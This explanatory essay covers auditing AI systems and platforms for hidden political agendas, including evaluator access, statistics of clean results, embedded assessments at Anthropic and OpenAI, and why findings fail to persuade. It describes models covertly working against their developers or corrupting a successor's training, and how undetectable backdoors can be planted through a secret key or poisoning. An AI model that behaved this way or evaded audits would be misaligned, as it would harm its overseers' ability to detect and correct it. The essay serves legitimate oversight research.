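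With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, then use the results to search for an input that makes the model misbehave. This is usually faster than guessing, and it can find strings that look like nonsense and that no human would think to type.

Internal access might also provide evidence against a hidden agenda. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that may be pandering to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not pander. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not adapting to the user's politics. However, this test would rarely clear a capable chatbot, because its internal activity will usually reflect what a user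 has plainly stated. A successful classifier would not prove pandering either, since the chatbot may represent the user's politics without adapting its answers to them.

### Objections to deeper access

In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about skewed outputs, though, because the TikTok researchers learned more from the recommendations than they would have from source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a related argument that audits need at least black-box access, because it shows how the actual system behaves, whatever is inside it, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. This argument doesn't settle which audits need more than that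 minimum.

Leaks are the most serious risk. A stolen copy of the weights would give a competitor or a criminal the whole model. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to let auditors work without taking anything away:

- The company can run the auditors' analyses on its own servers and return only the results. The auditors could first develop their methods on a mock model.
- Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.
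- Contracts and laws can punish disclosure, as they do for financial auditors.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from each other. But every auditor with sensitive material gives attackers another target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents are a good reason to have auditors work on the company's own systems instead of sending them the model.

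Another objection is that white-box work requires specialists, computing power and help from the company's engineers. Anthropic has said that its staff had to provide significant support for an early collaboration with METR. Developers can reduce the burden by sharing code and documentation. For example, a developer may have spent months finding settings that work for further training, and auditors without those settings would have to repeat the search.

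Finally, tools that examine a model's internals have so far been less useful than their advocates hoped. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test of 56 models, the best tools used only prompts, which weakens the practical case for white-box access. The case for seeing how a company built its model is stronger, because Lamerton and Roger found that a sample of 100 training conversations could expose a planted loyalty that prompting almost always failed to reveal.

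### What records add

Even an auditor who understood every weight in a model would not know whether a lean toward one party came from an instruction to staff or from the habits of human raters. Other records can help distinguish the two.

**Training data** can show that somebody deliberately taught the behaviour. For example, a thousand invented conversations praising one politician would be hard to explain as an accident. Auditors can use **earlier versions** of the model to find when a behaviour appeared, which narrows down the data and decisions they need to examine.

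**Change logs** do the same for feeds and system prompts, which a company can alter in minutes without training anything. **Staff communications** are the most direct evidence of purpose, and they can also support an innocent explanation, for example if engineers discussed a skew as an unwanted side effect and tried to remove it.

For METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions depended on this private evidence, so readers could see where they had to trust METR.

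A company that selects the records can leave out the incriminating ones, a version of the "independence by permission" that Michael Wagner saw at Meta. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing records that different people or systems produced. If the log shows a change to the ranking weights on 13 July, the code history should show it too, and the feeds that outsiders recorded should shift at about the same time. A shift with no matching log entry would suggest that the log is incomplete. Black-box recordings are useful even to an auditor with better access, because the company cannot edit them.

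The auditor also needs **proof that the tested system is the deployed one**. A standard calculation turns the file of weights into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight changes. The auditor can compare the fingerprint of the tested file with that of the file on the company's servers, if someone trustworthy can check the servers. The system prompt, filters, memory and search tool also have to match, because they can change how the system answers. In Convovo's test of GPT and Grok, both models named candidates through the developer interface, while the apps refused.

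An auditor without access to the servers can send the same questions to both systems and compare the answers. This would reveal a large difference, but not one that affects only rare inputs. For feeds on very large platforms, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act may eventually let researchers obtain the relevant internal records.

Records also cover periods that tests of a finished product miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, such as the model trying to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but a test just before release does seem unlikely to detect what happened months earlier.

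### What a clean result excludes

Suppose an auditor puts 3,000 varied political questions to a chatbot and finds no answer that promotes a particular party. If such answers occur at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of finding none is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If a system shows a behavior on 1 in 1,000 inputs, the chance of not seeing it in 3,000 independent tests is about 5%. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests and never sees the behavior can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, for inputs like those tested. As a rule of thumb, if the behavior never appears in *n* tests, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

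For a popular product, even that limit allows many partisan answers. If people asked the chatbot a hypothetical 10 million political questions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 partisan answers.

A clean result from 3,000 tests is almost no evidence against a rare trigger. If one input in a million sets off the behaviour, 3,000 tests have about a 0.3% chance of including such an input. The auditor would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The clean result is 99.7% likely if the trigger exists and certain if it does not, so a reader's initial 10% suspicion of such a trigger should fall only to 9.97%.

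These figures are also best cases. Three thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 3,000, because the model will probably treat them all alike. If the person or model grading the answers misses half of the partisan ones, the limit doubles to about 1 in 500.

A clean result is much more informative when the accusation is specific. Suppose the chatbot is accused of promoting one politician to users with extreme views, who account for 1 in 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have about a 74% chance of including none with those users. If the auditor instead writes 3,000 varied conversations with such users and finds no such promotion, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies specifically to conversations with them.

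The calculation changes if the suspected agenda is a slight lean, because no single answer can reveal it and the auditor has to compare compliance rates. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 requests on behalf of each party, and the chatbot fully complies with half of each set. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the chatbot could still favour either party by up to that much. Halving the margin would take four times as many requests.

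### Backdoors that no practical test can find

More testing does not always help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. Its theorems concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can make a tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The model performs normally on all other applications.

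What the theorems guarantee depends on the auditor's access:

| Auditor's access | What Goldwasser and colleagues proved | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A developer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. | Nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message |
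| Weights and training data | For certain simple training methods, nobody can feasibly distinguish a model with a backdoor from a clean one. | Certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard really are hard |

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the backdoors, but the assumptions imply that no realistic amount would be enough. The second result is narrower than the first because it does not cover how companies train large language models. Neither result shows that any commercial system contains such a backdoor.

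The theorems also matter less for most political accusations, because these backdoors respond only to inputs that someone with the key has altered. A feed that favours a party among millions of ordinary users has to do so on ordinary inputs, where auditors can measure it. The theorems do undermine a claim that a model contains no secret trigger, since an auditor could examine the model thoroughly and still miss one.

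A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), studies attackers who plant a backdoor by teaching a model a secret rule only through the labels on its training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If the model learns to recognise triggers from those examples, an auditor with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

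This helps an auditor who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an incident. It is much less useful to one who has never seen the suspected behaviour. It does not apply if a developer edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. An operator with a hidden agenda could do either, because they control the whole process.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that do not require finding the backdoor. Training the model a little more might disrupt the backdoor, but they show that some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can also work, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret changes that trigger the backdoor are. The auditor can also verify the training itself, for example by supplying the random numbers used in it. This takes a lot of resources and works best when the developer follows a standard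 procedure that the auditor can check.

### METR inside Anthropic

Checking how a company trains its models requires people inside the company. An embedded assessor is an evaluator who works inside an AI company under agreed terms of access and publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise.

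Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it could not publish all the information relevant to safety, because some would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

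Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that such an arrangement would not work. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help with staffing. But Anthropic invited METR and could still ask it to leave, which a bank cannot do to its government supervisor.

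METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

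The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, and the dispute did not concern a political agenda. But METR found the problem by comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private writing, which is also how an auditor would look for concealment. Outsiders with only the public report could not have made that comparison, and they still cannot check much of METR's work. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

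### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced the company's own programme on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the programme's main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
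| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

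The assessors can see far more than an ordinary user. Depending on the project, OpenAI may share earlier versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team can read models' raw written reasoning and examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

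The restrictions on publication are more significant. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other private information. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot have a finding redacted merely because it is unfavourable, but it can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind that finding. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also calls for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if assessors discovered a political bias a month before an election, a delay could make the finding useless to voters.

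Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that an employee's account of a secret instruction might never reach the public. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which helps readers distinguish a search that found nothing from one that OpenAI prevented.

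The scope was in dispute within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, EconoTimes, 2026). Before the dispute, many safety researchers had told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised.

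Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not show who is right, but under either account the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with an assessor. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

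### Matching the audit to the claim

None of the four OpenAI projects is designed to find out whether the company gave ChatGPT a political agenda. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the claims that it thinks a developer must be able to support:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
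3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

All four claims concern a model that works against its developer, so a model that secretly favoured a party because its developer wanted it to could pass every test. To test for an operator's agenda, assessors would need a different claim, such as "no one at the company has instructed staff to favour a party, and no training data or system prompt does so". They would also need access to the people and messages that could prove it false.

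Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This format would work for either kind of agenda. It spares evaluators the hopeless task of searching for anything that might be wrong, and it lets the public hold the company to its claims if a contradictory record emerges later.

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers time-limited audits of particular systems, while the highest requires continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A six-week pilot on models the company chose would presumably rank near the bottom. Transluce plans a simpler disclosure, describing its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from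 the AI Evaluator Forum.

An assurance level would be easy to misread without the claim it applies to. A company could earn a high level for showing that its model does not deceive its developers, then cite that level when someone accuses the model of favouring a party. The certificate should state the claim, the version of the system, the dates of the audit, and any records the auditors requested but did not receive.

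## Why findings often fail to change minds

Deeper access makes an audit more accurate, but people also have to believe the result. In 2018, Facebook tried to address conservatives' suspicions by hiring Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, to look into them. His report came out in August 2019, and critics on both sides rejected it.

### The Kyl review

Kyl and a team from the law firm Covington & Burling interviewed about 133 conservative lawmakers, organisations and individuals. *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) groups their complaints about Facebook into six categories: the ranking of posts, the content rules, the enforcement of the content rules, the advertising rules, the enforcement of the advertising rules, and the lack of conservatives among its staff and directors.

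Some of the complaints were specific enough to test. Several interviewees believed that Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, which favoured posts from friends and family, had cut the reach of conservative news more than that of liberal news. Facebook's records of reach before and after the change could have shown whether this was true. Others said moderators removed conservative posts more often, and cited mistaken removals of passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. To check this, an auditor would need a random sample of posts, including ones Facebook had left up, and reviewers who judged them without knowing Facebook's decisions.

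The review did neither of these things. In an interview, Kyl said that judging whether the complaints were valid would have meant examining Facebook's algorithms and decisions, which was "beyond the scope of what we were asked to do" (Bluey, 2019, *Jon Kyl Spoke to 133 Conservatives About Facebook Bias*). His team also chose to speak to people who had criticised Facebook or who they expected would. Such people would probably complain whether or not the company was biased, so their complaints have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Kyl acknowledged in the same interview that Facebook was a client of his firm and that the firm wanted to support it.

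The review had some practical results as a listening exercise. Facebook relaxed a rule it had used to reject anti-abortion advertisements that showed premature babies with medical tubes. It also hired staff to deal with outside groups, after smaller organisations complained that only large ones could get a mistake corrected.

Many people nevertheless treated the report as a verdict on bias. HuffPost said the audit had concluded that Facebook "shows no evidence of bias against conservative users", although the report contains no such conclusion. The National Center's *Conservatives Condemn Facebook Report Clearing Itself of Censorship Concerns* (2019) also assumed that the report had cleared Facebook. The National Center, which Kyl's team had reportedly interviewed, joined dozens of conservative leaders in condemning the report. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called the review "a smokescreen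 disguised as a solution". He wanted Facebook to give a trusted third party access to its algorithm, key documents and moderation rules (Hawley, *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook's Conservative Bias Audit*, 2019).

On the left, the advocacy group MediaJustice objected that the report provided no evidence of actual bias. The group cited studies by Media Matters, a liberal group, which found that conservative posts performed as well as or better than others. Those findings don't rule out suppression, since the posts might have done even better without it. Molloy (2019), a Media Matters writer, accused Facebook in *Facebook is gaslighting all of us with its audit* of giving in to the right by investigating "nonsense claims" at all.

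Engadget's *An independent report on Facebook's alleged liberal bias tells us nothing* (2019) was more accurate. The review had tested nothing, so neither side had much reason to change its mind after reading it.

### What Americans suspect

Suspicion of platforms is common in both parties. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,133 adults from February 2024. Pew asked a related question about political power in June 2026, and *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026) gives the answers by party. Both surveys count people who lean toward a party as its supporters.

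| Belief | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media sites probably censor political views they object to | 2024 | 93% | 74% |
| They very likely do so | 2024 | 66% | 25% |
| Big technology companies favour liberal views | 2024 | 71% | 22% |
| Big technology companies favour conservative views | 2024 | 6% | 25% |
| Social media companies have too much political power | 2026 | 71% | 69% |

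The share of Democrats who believed that social media companies censor rose from 62% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. Among Republicans, it was already 85% in 2018. Concern about the companies' political power has since eased. In 2024, 78% of all adults thought they had too much, compared with 69% in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026). Most of the drop was among Republicans, 84% of whom had previously held that view.

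The censorship figures don't measure belief in a hidden agenda, because platforms remove some posts openly. Someone who thinks a published rule against hate speech targets conservative opinions could answer that censorship is "very likely" without suspecting anything secret.

Republicans and Democrats agree more about which way chatbots lean. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study of how Americans rate chatbots' answers, both perceived a slant to the left, although Republicans thought it was stronger. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that people in this research also preferred more neutral answers.

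### Good reasons to doubt a finding

People who reject an audit are often right that it tested a different claim from the one in dispute. In Meta's 2020 deactivation experiment, for example, the treatment group left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the control group left for one, so the researchers measured only the effect of five extra weeks away. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, told Hendrix and Barrett (2024), in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, that no such study could "roll back the clock" to a world without Facebook. If two decades of social media have changed how politicians and journalists behave, a person who logs off for a few weeks is still affected by those changes.

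An audit that tests a chatbot with fresh accounts may also miss the effects of personalisation. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's test of ChatGPT's memory, the slant that memory added seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed. A user who notices a slant that the audit missed could therefore be right.

People can also reasonably discount an **auditor whom the audited company pays or chooses**. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had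 other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Political bias is harder to measure than smoke, so a friendly auditor of a platform has even more room for favourable judgements.

Readers may also have stronger evidence from elsewhere. Hendrix and Barrett argue that Facebook's leaked internal documents are more informative than the 2020 experiments. According to a Washington Post report they cite, the documents showed that company researchers had found ways to reduce polarization and conspiracy theories, but that executives often declined to use them. Someone who has read those documents has good reason not to let a few null results outweigh them, even though Hendrix and Barrett are long-standing critics of Meta and whistleblowers choose what to leak. However,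 the documents are stronger evidence of negligence than of secretly favouring a party.

Finally, **the system may have changed** since it was studied. Twitter has changed its owner, its name and most of its staff since it published a study of its own algorithm. Outsiders often can't update such a result. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also said it had no plans to allow another round of election research that year.

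### Two readers and one clean audit

Distrust of an auditor can keep two reasonable people apart even when they agree about everything else. Suppose two readers both put the chance that a platform has a hidden agenda at 80%. They then hear that an audit found nothing. Both accept the following invented figures:

- An honest auditor reports a clean result 30% of the time if the agenda exists and 90% of the time if it doesn't.
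- A captured auditor, one who serves the company, always reports a clean result.

The first reader is 90% sure that the auditor is honest, so they put the chance of a clean report at 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 if the agenda exists and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91 if it doesn't. Their odds that the agenda exists were 4 to 1 before the report, and multiplying them by 0.37/0.91 gives about 1.6 to 1, or 62%.

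The second reader is only 20% sure that the auditor is honest. The two chances are then 0.86 and 0.98. Because these are almost equal, this reader's belief falls only from 80% to 78%, and neither reader has made a mistake.

A more thorough audit would not help the second reader much. The last column of this table shows the results if an honest auditor misses an existing agenda 5% of the time instead of 30%.

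| Trust in the auditor | Belief after a clean audit | Belief after a clean, more thorough audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 18% |
| 90% | 62% | 39% |
| 20% | 78% | 77% |

Companies that give auditors more access will therefore persuade mainly people who already trust the auditors.

The report should also affect how much each reader trusts the auditor. Someone who thinks an agenda is likely expects an honest auditor to find it, so a clean report looks a little suspicious. The first reader's trust should fall from 90% to 79%. A third reader, whose trust also started at 90% but who put the chance of an agenda at 20%, should lower it only to 88%. Judging an auditor by the verdict is therefore partly correct reasoning, even though it can look like prejudice.

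In this example a captured auditor never accuses the company, so only an honest one could have written an unfavourable report. Such a report is seven times as likely if the agenda exists (70% against 10%), and both of the first two readers should become about 97% sure, however little they trusted the auditor before. This is why an admission against a company's interest, such as xAI's statement that someone had tampered with Grok's prompt, convinces people who would have dismissed a denial. The calculation assumes that the auditor's only possible loyalty is to the company. If the auditor might be working for the company's opponents, readers should discount its accusations similarly.

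### When doubt becomes bias

The calculation requires people to judge evidence consistently, and they often don't. **Motivated reasoning** means examining evidence more critically when its conclusion is unwelcome. In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. They all read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding that they didn't. The studies used different methods, and for half the students the researchers swapped which method produced which result. Each side still thought the study supporting its own view was better conducted.

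The students also said that reading this mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. That is harder to defend than doubting a surprising study, which a strong prior belief can justify, because two studies that point in opposite directions should not make both sides more confident.

This second result has not held up well. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). People on both sides generally shifted their views slightly toward the evidence they received. So people may unfairly criticise an audit they dislike and still learn something from it.

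The **hostile media effect** is the tendency of people on opposing sides to see the same coverage as biased against them. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone and colleagues showed 144 students American television reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut's refugee camps. On a scale from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average, and pro-Arab students rated it 6.7. The two groups also disagreed about the content. Pro-Israeli students thought 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students thought 26% were.

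The same thing probably happens with feeds, where people notice the posts that annoy them. But this effect explains only part of current opinion. Democrats in Pew's survey were about as likely to say that technology companies favoured liberals as that they favoured conservatives, and half saw no favouritism. The effect also can't explain why Democrats see a left slant in chatbots, which would favour them. Disagreement between two sides also doesn't prove that the coverage was balanced. Students with neutral or mixed views gave the Beirut reports 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli students' rating.

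Under the assumptions above, it is always an error to go further and treat a clean result as proof of concealment, as some people do. Even if the auditor is certainly captured, belief stays at 80%, because that auditor would report a clean result either way. A clean report should raise suspicion only if a guilty platform is more likely to receive one than an innocent platform. That can happen in special cases, such as when only guilty companies commission audits, but the accuser then needs evidence for that claim.

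The psychological evidence on this kind of thinking is mixed. *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) surveyed 137 students about the death of Princess Diana. The more students believed that she had faked her death, the more they also believed that she had been murdered. In a second survey, about Osama bin Laden, a general belief that officials were hiding something accounted for a similar link between contradictory theories. This suggests that the cover-up can matter more to believers than any particular story. But most respondents rejected both theories, which is enough to produce such a correlation. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen and colleagues, 2023) also found little sign that people believe contradictory theories at the same time.

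### Unequal suspensions

Researchers can sometimes answer a charge of bias by letting the people who suspect it help set the standard. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues did this with the complaint that Twitter punished conservatives more often, in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Nature, 2024).

In October 2020 researchers selected 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, so the complaint about unequal treatment was correct. The researchers then looked at the news sites these users had linked to before the election and found that the Trump group had shared far more links to low-quality sites.

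Because the experts who decide what counts as low quality could be accused of leaning left, the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary Americans, and then with ratings from Republicans only. The Trump group still shared more low-quality news. The researchers also found an association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries. Even a rule that ignored politics would therefore have led to more suspensions of conservatives.

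This is strong evidence against inferring bias from unequal suspensions alone. It doesn't show that Twitter's moderators were fair, because the researchers didn't know why the company suspended each account. Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which may explain some of the gap. Ordinary raters also tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, so a small but accurate conservative outlet could get low ratings even from Republicans. To test whether the moderators were fair, an auditor would need to compare how Twitter treated users from each side who broke the same rule.

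### Corrections do work, within limits

Corrections can reduce false beliefs, though people often assume they are useless or even "backfire" by strengthening those beliefs. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found no reliable case of backfire. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later.

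Evidence can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues With AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Unlike these conversations, an audit report normally answers a general question rather than addressing each reader's own reasons for belief.

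But people can accept a fact without changing sides. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020) that corrections of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate without changing how they felt about him. Similarly, a conservative might accept that a particular audit found no suppression and still distrust the platform. Surveys that measure only trust would miss this kind of success.

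The messenger's reputation also matters. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers warned Republicans that models like ChatGPT might lean left and Democrats that they might lean right. The perceived bias made the chatbot less persuasive. Because the two warnings made opposite claims about the same kind of model, an accusation of bias can reduce a chatbot's influence whether or not it is accurate. Accusations against auditors may well have the same effect.

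### Remedies

Choosing the right messenger is the simplest remedy. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested ways to refute the rumour that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. A refutation from a Republican politician, who might have gained from the rumour, was especially effective. Facebook seems to have had the same idea when it hired Kyl, but he had only a list of complaints to present, not a factual claim like the one in Berinsky's study.

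**Auditors acceptable to both sides** might do better. Hawley demanded a "trusted third party" but did not say who has to trust it. The solution in Gujarat was to stop audited firms from choosing their auditors. A platform could similarly pay into a fund from which someone else hires the auditor. Alternatively, the company and its accusers could each name one auditor, and those two would agree on a third, as often happens in commercial arbitration.

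Some evidence suggests that involving both sides builds trust. X's Community Notes system attaches a correction to a post only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In *Community Notes Increase Trust in Fact-checking on Social Media* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues showed 1,810 Americans posts with different kinds of warnings. People on both the left and the right trusted community notes more than simple labels saying that fact-checkers had found a post misleading. But the notes also explained what was wrong with the post, which seems to account for much of their advantage. An audit report that shows its reasoning may therefore gain more trust than one that relies on the auditor's credentials.

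**Agreeing on the test in advance** addresses motivated reasoning more directly. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions. Telling students to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they were told to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. If an accuser and a company approve a method before anyone knows the result, they have to make much the same judgement. They would need to agree on the accounts, the period, the baseline and how large a gap would count as bias. This would be especially useful for the rival claims about X, since each side could otherwise pick the measure that suits it.

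Opponents can also carry out research together, which psychologists call **adversarial collaboration**. Daniel Kahneman had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator and published *Income and Emotional Well-being* in 2023. They agreed that happiness does plateau, but only for about the least happy fifth of people.

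Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on predictions in advance, and a consortium tested them on 256 people in a study published in Nature in 2025. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. During the project, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling one of the theories pseudoscience. An agreed test can show which prediction failed, but a theory's supporters can still decide that the prediction wasn't essential.

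Political accusations are probably closer to the second case. Kahneman and Killingsworth both wanted to know the answer, whereas a campaign group may raise money from the dispute and a platform may prefer it to stay unresolved. Kyl thought Facebook might never satisfy its critics on the right, according to The Washington Times (2019). A jointly designed audit could still influence people who have not taken a public position, and it would make it harder for either side to refuse the test.
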